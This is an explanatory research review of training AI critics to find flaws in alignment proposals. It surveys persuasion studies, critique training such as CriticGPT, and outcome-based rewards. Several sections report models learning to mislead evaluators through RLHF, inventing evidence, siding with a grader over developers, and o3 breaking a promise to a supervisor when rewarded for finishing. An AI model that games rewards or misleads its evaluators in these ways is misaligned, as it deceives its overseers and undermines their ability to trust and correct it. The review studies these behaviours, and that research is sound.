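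Before training, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its listeners' agreement by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Training it to imitate its own successful conversations brought this to 12.7, and reinforcement learning brought it to 21.8. A Qwen model of the same size gained less, and it became less persuasive than before with Phi-4, a listener that was not used in its training. The Qwen model had apparently learned what persuades one particular audience, which is a risk for any critic rewarded by a single forum or judge.

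In 2025, ChangeMyView's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum, in a field experiment its users had not agreed to. Some of the accounts claimed personal histories, such as surviving sexual assault. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. Of the three versions they tried, a model fine-tuned on delta-winning comments did worst.

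Ethics aside, the experiment provides little evidence of how good the arguments were. The invented life stories were false evidence that posters could not check, and the draft did not report whether the comments had found real mistakes. The human figure came from ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer, so the comparison may be unfair.

### When persuasion informs

People often change their minds because they learn something relevant, and when they do, a reward for persuasion encourages a model to provide that information. The political experiments give this some support. In fact-checking, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, and evidence persuaded people more than moral appeals did. A good critique can also persuade by telling readers something relevant that they did not know.

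People may respond to the amount of information without being able to judge its quality. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with crowd workers, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including world champions. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

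Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

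An alignment researcher reading a critique is better placed than these participants, because the researcher knows the field, has the proposal at hand and can spend an afternoon on it. Information helps the researcher most when the critique makes a few claims that can be checked, and much less when it makes thirty or when the important one concerns an experiment that nobody else can repeat.

The number of claims also matters if volume impresses readers. Suppose one critic writes only the persuasion critique of human feedback, and another adds nine weaker objections to it. The second critic would get a higher reward, even though it found nothing else important and gave the proposal's author nine more points to answer. Developers could limit each critique to one objection, as the 2026 experiments limited the length of replies. This would remove the reward for volume, but critics could still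 be rewarded for a single objection that is persuasive but false.

### Approval without the evidence

An earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators have little chance to check a model's output. Training raised approval but barely changed correctness, so the 35 readers who judged answers about passages and the ten students who judged programs became less reliable.

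| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgments before training | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, reward model built from general chat ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

When the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, readers were wrong more than half the time. The trained model became better at inventing evidence, including statistics, and at defending a wrong answer consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

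In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward model for the passage task never saw the passage. The model that wrote the answers saw so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. It had no way to learn which answers were right, so it could improve only its arguments.

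Chandna and colleagues then gave both models enough of the passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the text. They re-ran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object that the experiment provides little evidence about how often this happens in normal training.

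Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply that appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. But the original paper presented the setup as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

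The challenge weakens this experiment's support for the persuasion critique of human feedback. Training did not teach the model to mislead when the right answer was available and the reward model could recognise it. Developers of a critic can easily apply part of this lesson by giving the reward model the whole proposal along with the critique. But some questions about a proposal have no answer in its text, such as whether a method that works on current models will still work on much more capable ones. A judge of critiques about such questions can't look up the answer even with the whole proposal, just as the reward model couldn't without the passage.

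### Learning what the grader likes

A model can also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, regardless of what its developers want. This is hard to detect because what the grader rewards is usually what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed.

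The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. For one copy, the documents said that the automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. For the other copy, they said the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses some feature f, such as double quotation marks, then

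gap = R(grader prefers f, leaders oppose it) − R(grader opposes f, leaders prefer it).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap at four points during a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over both users and leaders grew during training, while the balance between users and leaders changed much less.

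They also tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs for its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said that it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

The rise during training is better established than the size of the gap at any one time. To check the method, the researchers trained a model to please users, but on three of four tests it still leaned slightly towards the grader. They attributed this to the model's weak training. Most of the evidence also comes from coding, where signs of a grader are easy to spot.

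If a critic developed the same tendency, it might go unnoticed as long as graders rewarded the critic for finding real flaws. The tendency would appear when the critic criticized a proposal that its graders admired. Developers could check for it with the same method, by training two copies of the critic on documents that describe opposite tastes among forum readers and then comparing the two copies' critiques of the same proposal.

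### A critic rewarded by upvotes

None of these models was asked to find flaws, and most political opinions have no agreed right answer, so the results can't show how many real flaws a critic rewarded with upvotes would find. But they suggest that it would probably favour objections readers already believe, and might well pack more of them into each critique. It would have little reason to avoid claims that readers can't check, and readers couldn't mark it down for missing a flaw they don't know about.

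These habits may be weaker on a specialist forum, where readers know more than the people in the persuasion experiments, might downvote padding, and can correct a false objection like the earlier one about cost. But these readers vote on critiques that people wrote to make a point. A critic trained on the votes can produce thousands of critiques and keep whatever style scores best. The votes may then be a poor guide to the quality of its critiques, even if they were a decent guide for the human ones, so developers would need experts to check samples from before and after training.

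Votes may be safer for choosing examples to imitate than as a reward, because imitation did not reduce accuracy in the political experiments. But imitation also didn't make the models more persuasive, and the gain in accuracy may have come from copying stronger models' conversations. A critic that imitates highly rated critiques could likewise learn to sound like a careful researcher without getting better at finding flaws. The written replies to a critique may be more useful than its score, because if a reply shows that an objection is false, developers can leave it out of the training data, however many votes it received.

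## OpenAI's critics of summaries and code

In 2022 and 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques, first of summaries and then of code. Current models are far more capable, but the experiments still provide unusually direct evidence. Both included texts with planted errors, so the researchers could check whether a critique found a known error and did not have to rely on whether readers liked it.

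### Learning from critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) worked with short summaries that answer a question about a passage. Contractors read a passage and several model-written summaries, rated each summary from 1 to 7, and listed its flaws roughly in order of importance. They were told to describe one specific problem per critique and to avoid general complaints such as "This answer could be better". For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. The training data contained 15,277 critiques of this kind.

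Supervised fine-tuning then taught a single model several related tasks. It learned to write summaries, to say whether a summary had any flaws, to write a critique, and to say whether a critique was valid and helpful. For the last task, contractors judged more than 41,000 critiques that the model had written. The model's helpfulness score for a new critique is

h = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers.

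The helpfulness label does not record how much a flaw matters. For a summary about US human rights policy, the model wrote five critiques, all about the spelling of "principals", and three were labeled "helpful". For a summary about measures against the coronavirus, the model gave 0.78 to a critique that caught a false statement about a Navy ship and 0.89 to a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant. Both critiques counted as helpful. A model trained on such labels to critique alignment proposals could do well by correcting typos.

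Overall, people found the model's critiques helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, a general-purpose assistant, but much less often than critiques written by people.

### Flaws that readers found with help

A model that is worse than a person at critiquing can still help that person if it finds different flaws. To test this, Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list the flaws in summaries of passages they had not seen before. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written others honestly. The rest were deliberately misleading, each with a flaw that its writer had tried to hide.

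| Type of summary | Measurement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | Summaries in which readers reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written | Average rating, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading | Readers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading | Critiques that the summary's writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading | Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

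Readers with help reported about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three types of summary. But nobody had a list of the flaws in the model-written summaries or the honest human ones, so a reader who accepted a false objection would seem to have found a flaw. The misleading summaries avoid this problem because each one's writer had recorded its hidden flaw and could check other people's critiques against it.

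The critic clearly helped readers find flaws in these summaries, although they still missed more than half of the hidden ones. The share of critiques that were valid barely changed, but readers wrote more critiques in total, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Across the experiment, minor critiques increased the most, while major and critical ones increased less.

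The setup favoured the critic because the passage contained the evidence needed to check most critiques. Contractors were instructed to read only as much of it as they needed, so the model may have helped partly by making up for reading they had skipped. But someone who has read every word of an alignment proposal may still not know whether an objection to it is right.

### Detecting a flaw without stating it

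A model might also be able to tell that a text is bad without saying what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues looked for this by comparing how well the same model could generate summaries, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. They had the model write two summaries, then selected one in three different ways. To measure generation alone, they selected one at random. To measure discrimination, they selected the one the model considered less likely to have a flaw. To measure critiquing, they had the model criticize both summaries, asked a person how severe the criticized flaws were, and selected the summary with the milder criticism.

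The score of each method was how often people preferred its choice to a summary drawn at random from the same pair, with a tie counting as half a win. Choosing at random scores 50%. A method that always picks the best of N summaries scores

1 − 1/(2N),

which is 75% for two summaries, because half the time the random draw is the same summary.

For summaries, discrimination scored higher than critiquing, and the difference was about the same in small and large models. Discrimination also scored higher on logic puzzles, but critiquing scored higher on addition and reading-comprehension questions. On all the tasks except summaries, a program that knew the right answers, rather than a person, checked the model's objections. The program's access to the answers may explain why critiquing scored higher on some of these tasks.

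Saunders and colleagues conclude that models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into their critiques. A model's low rating of a summary could come from many faint patterns, much as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. Imitation training also teaches the model to write the critique a contractor would have written, which may not describe the problem that led to the model's low rating.

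The researchers also offer a less interesting explanation, which is that the model might associate a contractor's writing style with summaries that are often flawed. It could then rate a summary correctly without finding anything to criticize.

The later study of code found cases of the reverse, where critics caught bugs that classifiers missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A good rating from a model therefore doesn't justify ending the search for flaws in an alignment proposal. If a model rates a proposal poorly but writes only weak critiques of it, developers have a reason to ask for more critiques.

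### Training a critic on inserted bugs

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, with human feedback, as OpenAI trained ChatGPT. But first they had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

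The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the inserted bug, missed other severe problems, contained nitpicks or invented problems, and was concise. They also gave each critique an overall rating. A reward model trained on the overall ratings then guided the critic's reinforcement learning.

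CriticGPT was therefore trained for approval, like the models rewarded with votes, but its raters already knew about one serious flaw, which made their judgments more consistent. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about its other qualities, and they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

The inserted bugs seem to have mattered a great deal. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered programs, the critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, although GPT-4, not people, did the rating in this test.

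Alignment researchers could use a similar method. They could take a careful proposal, change one step so that the proposal's safety test uses only examples the model saw in training, and record the change. Raters who knew about the change could then tell whether a critique had found it, even if they would have missed it themselves. Researchers have already planted errors in research papers in a similar way.

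But a critic can overfit to the kinds of flaws people plant. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on natural bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average and harder for people to catch. If contributors mostly plant missing steps and contradictions in alignment proposals, the critic may stop mentioning implausible assumptions.

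### Bugs found and bugs invented

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower performance mainly to shorter reviews and partly to gaps in their knowledge of software libraries. They estimate that a model without CriticGPT's special training would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT's performance on inserted bugs.

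Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human critiques in 62.8% of comparisons on natural bugs, which were bugs that ChatGPT had made and a person had already caught. On the same kind of bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's critiques in 62.7% of comparisons.

One of CriticGPT's critiques mixed good and bad points. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-copy", would also pass the check. This is a serious security flaw. But CriticGPT also warned that opening files only for reading could "create unintended vulnerabilities", which exaggerates a minor point about a feature nobody had asked for.

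McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a nitpick or an invented problem. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

They built a search method that lets developers adjust this trade-off without retraining the critic. Each of CriticGPT's comments follows a quotation from the program. The search makes the critic begin a quotation, has it write four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each, and stops after four rounds. This produces 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques of various lengths, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

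reward model's score + λ × number of quotations.

The search adds λ to a critique's score for each comment it contains. Suppose a critique with two comments has a score of 1.8 and one with five comments has a score of 1.0. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 2.0 and 1.5, and the search picks the short critique. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 2.8 and 3.5, and it picks the long one. With a higher λ, the chosen critiques report more real bugs and more false ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would require repeating the whole process for each one.

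Human reviewers can also remove invented bugs. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, and more comprehensive than those of people working alone. But OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing an invented bug.

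Newer models still make more mistakes than good human critics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Three AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer. But 92.3% of the human reviewer's comments were correct, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower.

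### Helpful critiques and correct verdicts

A reader may approve of a critique, learn about a flaw from it, or judge the text better because of it. The two OpenAI studies measured all three effects, with very different results.

| Measurement | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers approve of the critique? | More often than of InstructGPT's, less often than of human ones | Preferred to human critiques of natural bugs in 63% of comparisons |
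| Does it reveal a known flaw? | With help, readers found 45% of hidden flaws instead of 27% | The critic caught more inserted bugs than contractors did |
| Does it help people choose the better answer? | Small gain, within the noise | No significant gain |

McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques help people judge which solution to a difficult programming competition problem is correct. They gave contractors two solutions, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, along with a model-written critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide and could not run the code. The critiques did not help them significantly, even though similar critics did well at finding inserted bugs.

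The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search method. A stronger critic might well have helped, but the result shows that success on inserted bugs does not guarantee better verdicts on harder problems.

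Saunders and colleagues found something similar when they asked people to choose the better of two summaries. They treated the combined judgment of five people as the correct answer. Human-written critiques improved accuracy, but any gain from model-written ones was too small to distinguish from noise. Critiques can therefore improve verdicts, but the model's were not good enough to do so reliably.

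In another test, CriticGPT did seem to improve verdicts on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. However, the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have been too easily persuaded, and there was no independent record of which answers were wrong to check their verdicts against.

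### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A critic can correctly judge that a text is flawed without understanding the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets that test the two abilities separately. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and they include explanations of the errors, many of them written or checked by experts. A model or person has to decide whether a text is flawed and, if it is, identify the recorded error. Recchia and colleagues also gave these tasks to human experts.

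| Material | Experts' verdicts that were correct | Flaws for which experts named the recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers to hard medical questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Lojban arguments, sentence by sentence | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The experts were often right that something was wrong but described a different error from the recorded one. Some may have found another real problem, so the lower figures probably understate their ability. Similarly, GPT-4o's verdicts on graduate-level science questions were about as good as those of stronger models, but it was much worse at identifying the error.

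The hardest material was arguments that reach the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning. Experts named the recorded error in only 26.4% of these, and models also did poorly. An alignment proposal can pose the same difficulty if it recommends a method that works but gives a bad argument for why the method is safe. A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts would get no reward for finding that mistake.

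Rewarding any plausible objection would be worse still. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) asked five models to review flawed claims, and a person then read 100 of the reviews. All 100 raised some objection, so a test that counted any objection as a success would have given the models a perfect score, but only 44 identified the actual flaw. *Counsel* (2026) uses an additional label for critiques that point to the right place but explain the error badly. That label would suit a critique that attacks an alignment proposal's central assumption for a bad reason.

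### Helping people judge for themselves

OpenAI now uses a model to review every proposed change to its internal code, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), a talk by one of CriticGPT's developers. Trębacz reports that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The model does much better when it can see the whole code base instead of only the change. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on it too much. The reactions measure approval, so they can't show whether this is happening.

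In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied over-reliance on an AI assistant by changing what it showed to people checking facts. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. In the main comparison, the researchers used 280 sentences that the assistant was unsure about.

When people saw only the search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had misjudged. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached 86% where the assistant was right, but they did worse than people working alone where it was wrong. Once participants had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the assistant's confidence, made them less accurate than they were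 without help.

A critic of alignment proposals could follow the more successful design by quoting an assumption and the result that seems to contradict it, without giving an overall verdict. This would be harder for objections that depend on a long chain of reasoning, since the reasoning makes up most of the objection. It may also be unnecessary for experts, who could turn out like the practised fact-checkers.

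Another option is to give readers an opposing argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group had more room to improve because it started with more mistaken beliefs, and its final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Weaker AI judges benefited less consistently, and debate made some of them less accurate.

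This gives some reason to train critics to answer other critiques as well as proposals. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) explores the related idea of having people judge critiques of critiques, and suggests that this can make the task easier by shifting attention from details to general principles. But whether an objection to an alignment proposal is right may depend on the details. A second critic could, for example, supply the fact that refutes the earlier objection about the cost of human feedback.

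## Critics rewarded when their advice fixes the answer

OpenAI trained its code critic on people's ratings of critiques. Developers can instead reward a critic when its advice turns a wrong answer into a right one. This method needs few or no human critiques, so it is the main alternative to learning from human records.

It also avoids a problem with rewarding a critic for resembling people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for making the same criticisms as humans, and the model learned to write too many criticisms so that more would match. When the reward was changed to also penalize unmatched criticisms, the model learned over long training to repeat the same criticism.

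Rewarding the outcome requires a loop with four steps. A model called the reviser answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, the reviser writes a new answer, and a check marks both answers as right (1) or wrong (0). Then

reward = mark of the revised answer − mark of the original answer.

The critic earns 1 if the reviser corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one, and 0 if nothing changes.

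Suppose the question asks for the average speed of a train that covers 180 kilometres in 2.5 hours. The reviser multiplies the two numbers and answers 450 kilometres an hour instead of 72. A vague critic writes, "There may be a mistake in the reasoning, so check each step." A precise critic writes, "Speed is distance divided by time, but the solution multiplies them." On a similar question that the reviser answered correctly, the vague critic repeats its comment and the precise one says the answer is right. The table gives invented average rewards over many revisions.

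| Feedback | Original answer wrong | Original answer right | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Vague | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Precise | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |

The vague comment helps a little when the answer is wrong, but it also causes the reviser to abandon some right answers, so it is worse overall than no comment. Reinforcement learning would make the precise critique more likely, and nobody would have to read either one.

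### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried rewards of this kind on school mathematics, with disappointing results. One reward was for a correct revision and another was for an improvement on the original answer. These two rank critiques of the same answer identically, because the critic can't change whether the original was right. Both made the critic too cautious, so the reviser turned fewer right answers wrong but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. A third reward gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It made the critic too aggressive, so the reviser fixed more wrong answers but still turned too many right ones wrong.

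Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other. The revision is a poor guide to whether the critic's verdict was correct. A critic may notice that an answer is wrong but give advice that the reviser can't use. It then gets the same reward as a critic that approved the wrong answer.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody revises anything. In the second, the reward is

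mark of the revised answer + β × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0),

where β sets how much the verdict counts. A penalty also keeps the critic from drifting too far from what it learned in the first stage.

The table shows the results for a critic and reviser with 7 billion parameters each. MATH contains competition problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revision.

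| Critic | MATH, final answers right | GSM8K, final answers right | AQuA, final answers right | MATH, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Imitates example critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over having no critic, while the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. Imitation helped on two datasets but made the reviser worse on AQuA. *RefCritic* (2025), which also rewards both verdicts and revisions, found that imitation alone did not produce comprehensive critiques. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found support for the two stages in a different task, building web pages that a program then tests. Using either reward alone, or mixing the two from the start, did worse than combining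 them in stages.

The critic judged answers much less accurately on unfamiliar material. Xi and colleagues paired it with a reviser ten times its size on TheoremQA, a set of harder questions from mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. The reviser's first answers were right only 21% of the time, so a critic that rejected everything would have given the correct verdict 79% of the time. The trained critic was correct 47% of the time. The competing critics scored 21% to 23%, about what a critic would get by approving everything. A critic trained on mathematics might also approve too many alignment proposals.

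### Comparing the text before and after

Many tasks have no right answer to check. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced the check with a model that compares the two versions. For each critique, the reviser writes M new responses. The critique's utility is

U = (1/M) × Σⱼ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers revision j to the original, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. The researchers used five revisions and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. If the revision won six of the ten comparisons, tied two and lost two, the critique's utility would be 0.7.

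The critics were trained on dialogue, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. For comparison, other critics were trained on a model's preferences between critiques, which resembles OpenAI's method with a model in place of the human raters. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic, training on revisions gave an average utility of 0.84, and training on preferences between critiques gave 0.73. Revising without a critic also gave 0.73. On GSM8K, where answers can be checked, the revised answers were right 71% of the time with the critic trained on revisions and 61% with the critic trained on preferences.

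People's opinions of the critiques did not predict these results well. In 200 comparisons, annotators only slightly favoured critiques from the critic trained on revisions (38% to 29.5%) but clearly favoured the revisions those critiques led to (47.5% to 27%). In dialogue, they preferred the other critic's critiques. Yu and colleagues found that the other critic often analysed errors more thoroughly but gave vaguer suggestions.

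This is evidence against using approval of critiques as a reward, but a reward based on the revised answer still depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge favours longer texts, a critic can earn a high reward by asking for more detail. The generic complaint about too little detail, from the four critiques of human feedback, would then earn a high reward on almost any proposal.

### Naming an error that can be checked

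*RLAC* (2025) drops the revision and checks the objection itself. A writer produces a text, the critic names one error that it probably contains, and an external check decides whether the error is real. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the writer 0. If it isn't, the writer earns 1 and the critic 0. The training aims at

max over writers, min over critics, of the average R(text, c),

where R is 0 if the alleged error c is real and 1 if it isn't. The idea is that a text has no errors if even the best critic can't find one, so nobody has to check every claim.

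When the writer produced biographies, the critic had to give the number of a sentence and state its false claim in at most eight words. The check first confirmed that the sentence made the claim, so the critic couldn't earn a reward by misquoting. It then looked the claim up in Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by a model with 8 billion parameters, training cut the average number of false facts from 12.0 to 3.0 and raised the number of correct ones from 22.5 to 24.3. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checks every fact reached 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks.

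For code, the critic wrote an input meant to make the program fail, and the check compared the program's output with that of a trusted solution. RLAC raised the average score on coding tests from 55.1 to 56.6, while a method that ran full sets of tests reached 55.9. The gain is small, but RLAC ran about 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the other method.

The result depended on the check. When the researchers replaced its decisions with random ones, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. With a critic that did not learn during training, the share of correct facts was about the same as with a learning critic, but partly because the writer included fewer facts, with 17.8 correct ones per biography instead of 21.6.

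Critics can therefore learn to find errors without imitating people if something reliable checks their work. The reward discourages false objections but, like the helpfulness label for OpenAI's critiques of summaries, doesn't reflect how important an error is. The biography critic gets the same reward for catching a wrong birth year as for catching a wrong profession.

### When the reviser does the critic's work

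A capable reviser may find and fix a flaw by itself even after a useless critique. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) averages over several revisions to reduce noise in the reward, but this doesn't help if the reviser fixes the flaw every time. Subtracting the improvement made without a critique would give a fairer measure of the critic. But it would lower the rewards of two critiques of the same answer equally, so it wouldn't help distinguish them during training.

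Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured the problem on writing tasks with no right answer. They kept the original texts and the reviser the same and changed only the feedback.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Gain in writing score, from 72.33 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different text | 0.55 |
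| Trained critic's critique of this text | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain would have happened without any critique, but the rest depended on a critique that fitted the text.

A judge model provided the reward for training this critic. It read the task, both versions and the critique, then assessed whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. Critics trained with this reward did better than those rewarded only for the final text (a gain of 2.11) or only for the critique's apparent quality (1.90). In a separate comparison, the judge rated larger critics' critiques higher, but these barely improved the revisions. Larger revisers made much better use of the same critique.

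Three students compared texts on 50 prompts and broadly agreed with the automatic scores. A second judge model from another company picked the same best critique for 89.5% of the prompts it rescored. Neither test shows that the weaknesses alleged in the critiques were real, since both judges could misjudge good writing in the same way.

A weak reviser can also make a good critique look useless by failing to carry out its advice, and a compliant one can abandon a right answer because a critic objected. *ReCrit* (2026) addresses compliance by giving the reviser a different reward for each of the four combinations of right or wrong before and after revision. A human author revising a proposal could make the same mistakes. If the author drops a sound idea after a confident but false objection, the revision is poor evidence of the critique's quality.

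### Replacing the check for alignment proposals

Alignment proposals lack such a check, and a reward for removing flaws could also encourage revisions that claim less, as happened with the biographies. Deleting the earlier proposal's claim about questions that raters can't answer could resolve the persuasion critique, but that claim was the reason for wanting the method.

Small experiments can check some objections. After running about 28,000 changes to machine-learning programs, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Less, Evolve More*, trained critics to predict whether such a change would raise a program's score, lower it or leave it the same. Their best critic was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a smaller critic that could reason freely fell from 54.6% to 40.3% during reinforcement learning, as its analyses became shorter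 and it came to rely on superficial shortcuts. One that had to compare the programs before and after the change on a fixed list of criteria rose from 55.6% to 60.7%.

For alignment, an experiment could test a prediction about current models that follows from an objection, as Wen and colleagues did for the persuasion critique. The later dispute over their setup shows that such a result may not settle whether the objection is right.

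Other objections come with their own evidence. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) counts a critique as valid only if it includes something a verifier can check with limited effort, such as a counterexample, a failing test or an internal contradiction. This standard would work for a mistake in a proof or for two incompatible assumptions in a proposal, but it would not reward a well-founded doubt about an assumption that nobody can yet test.

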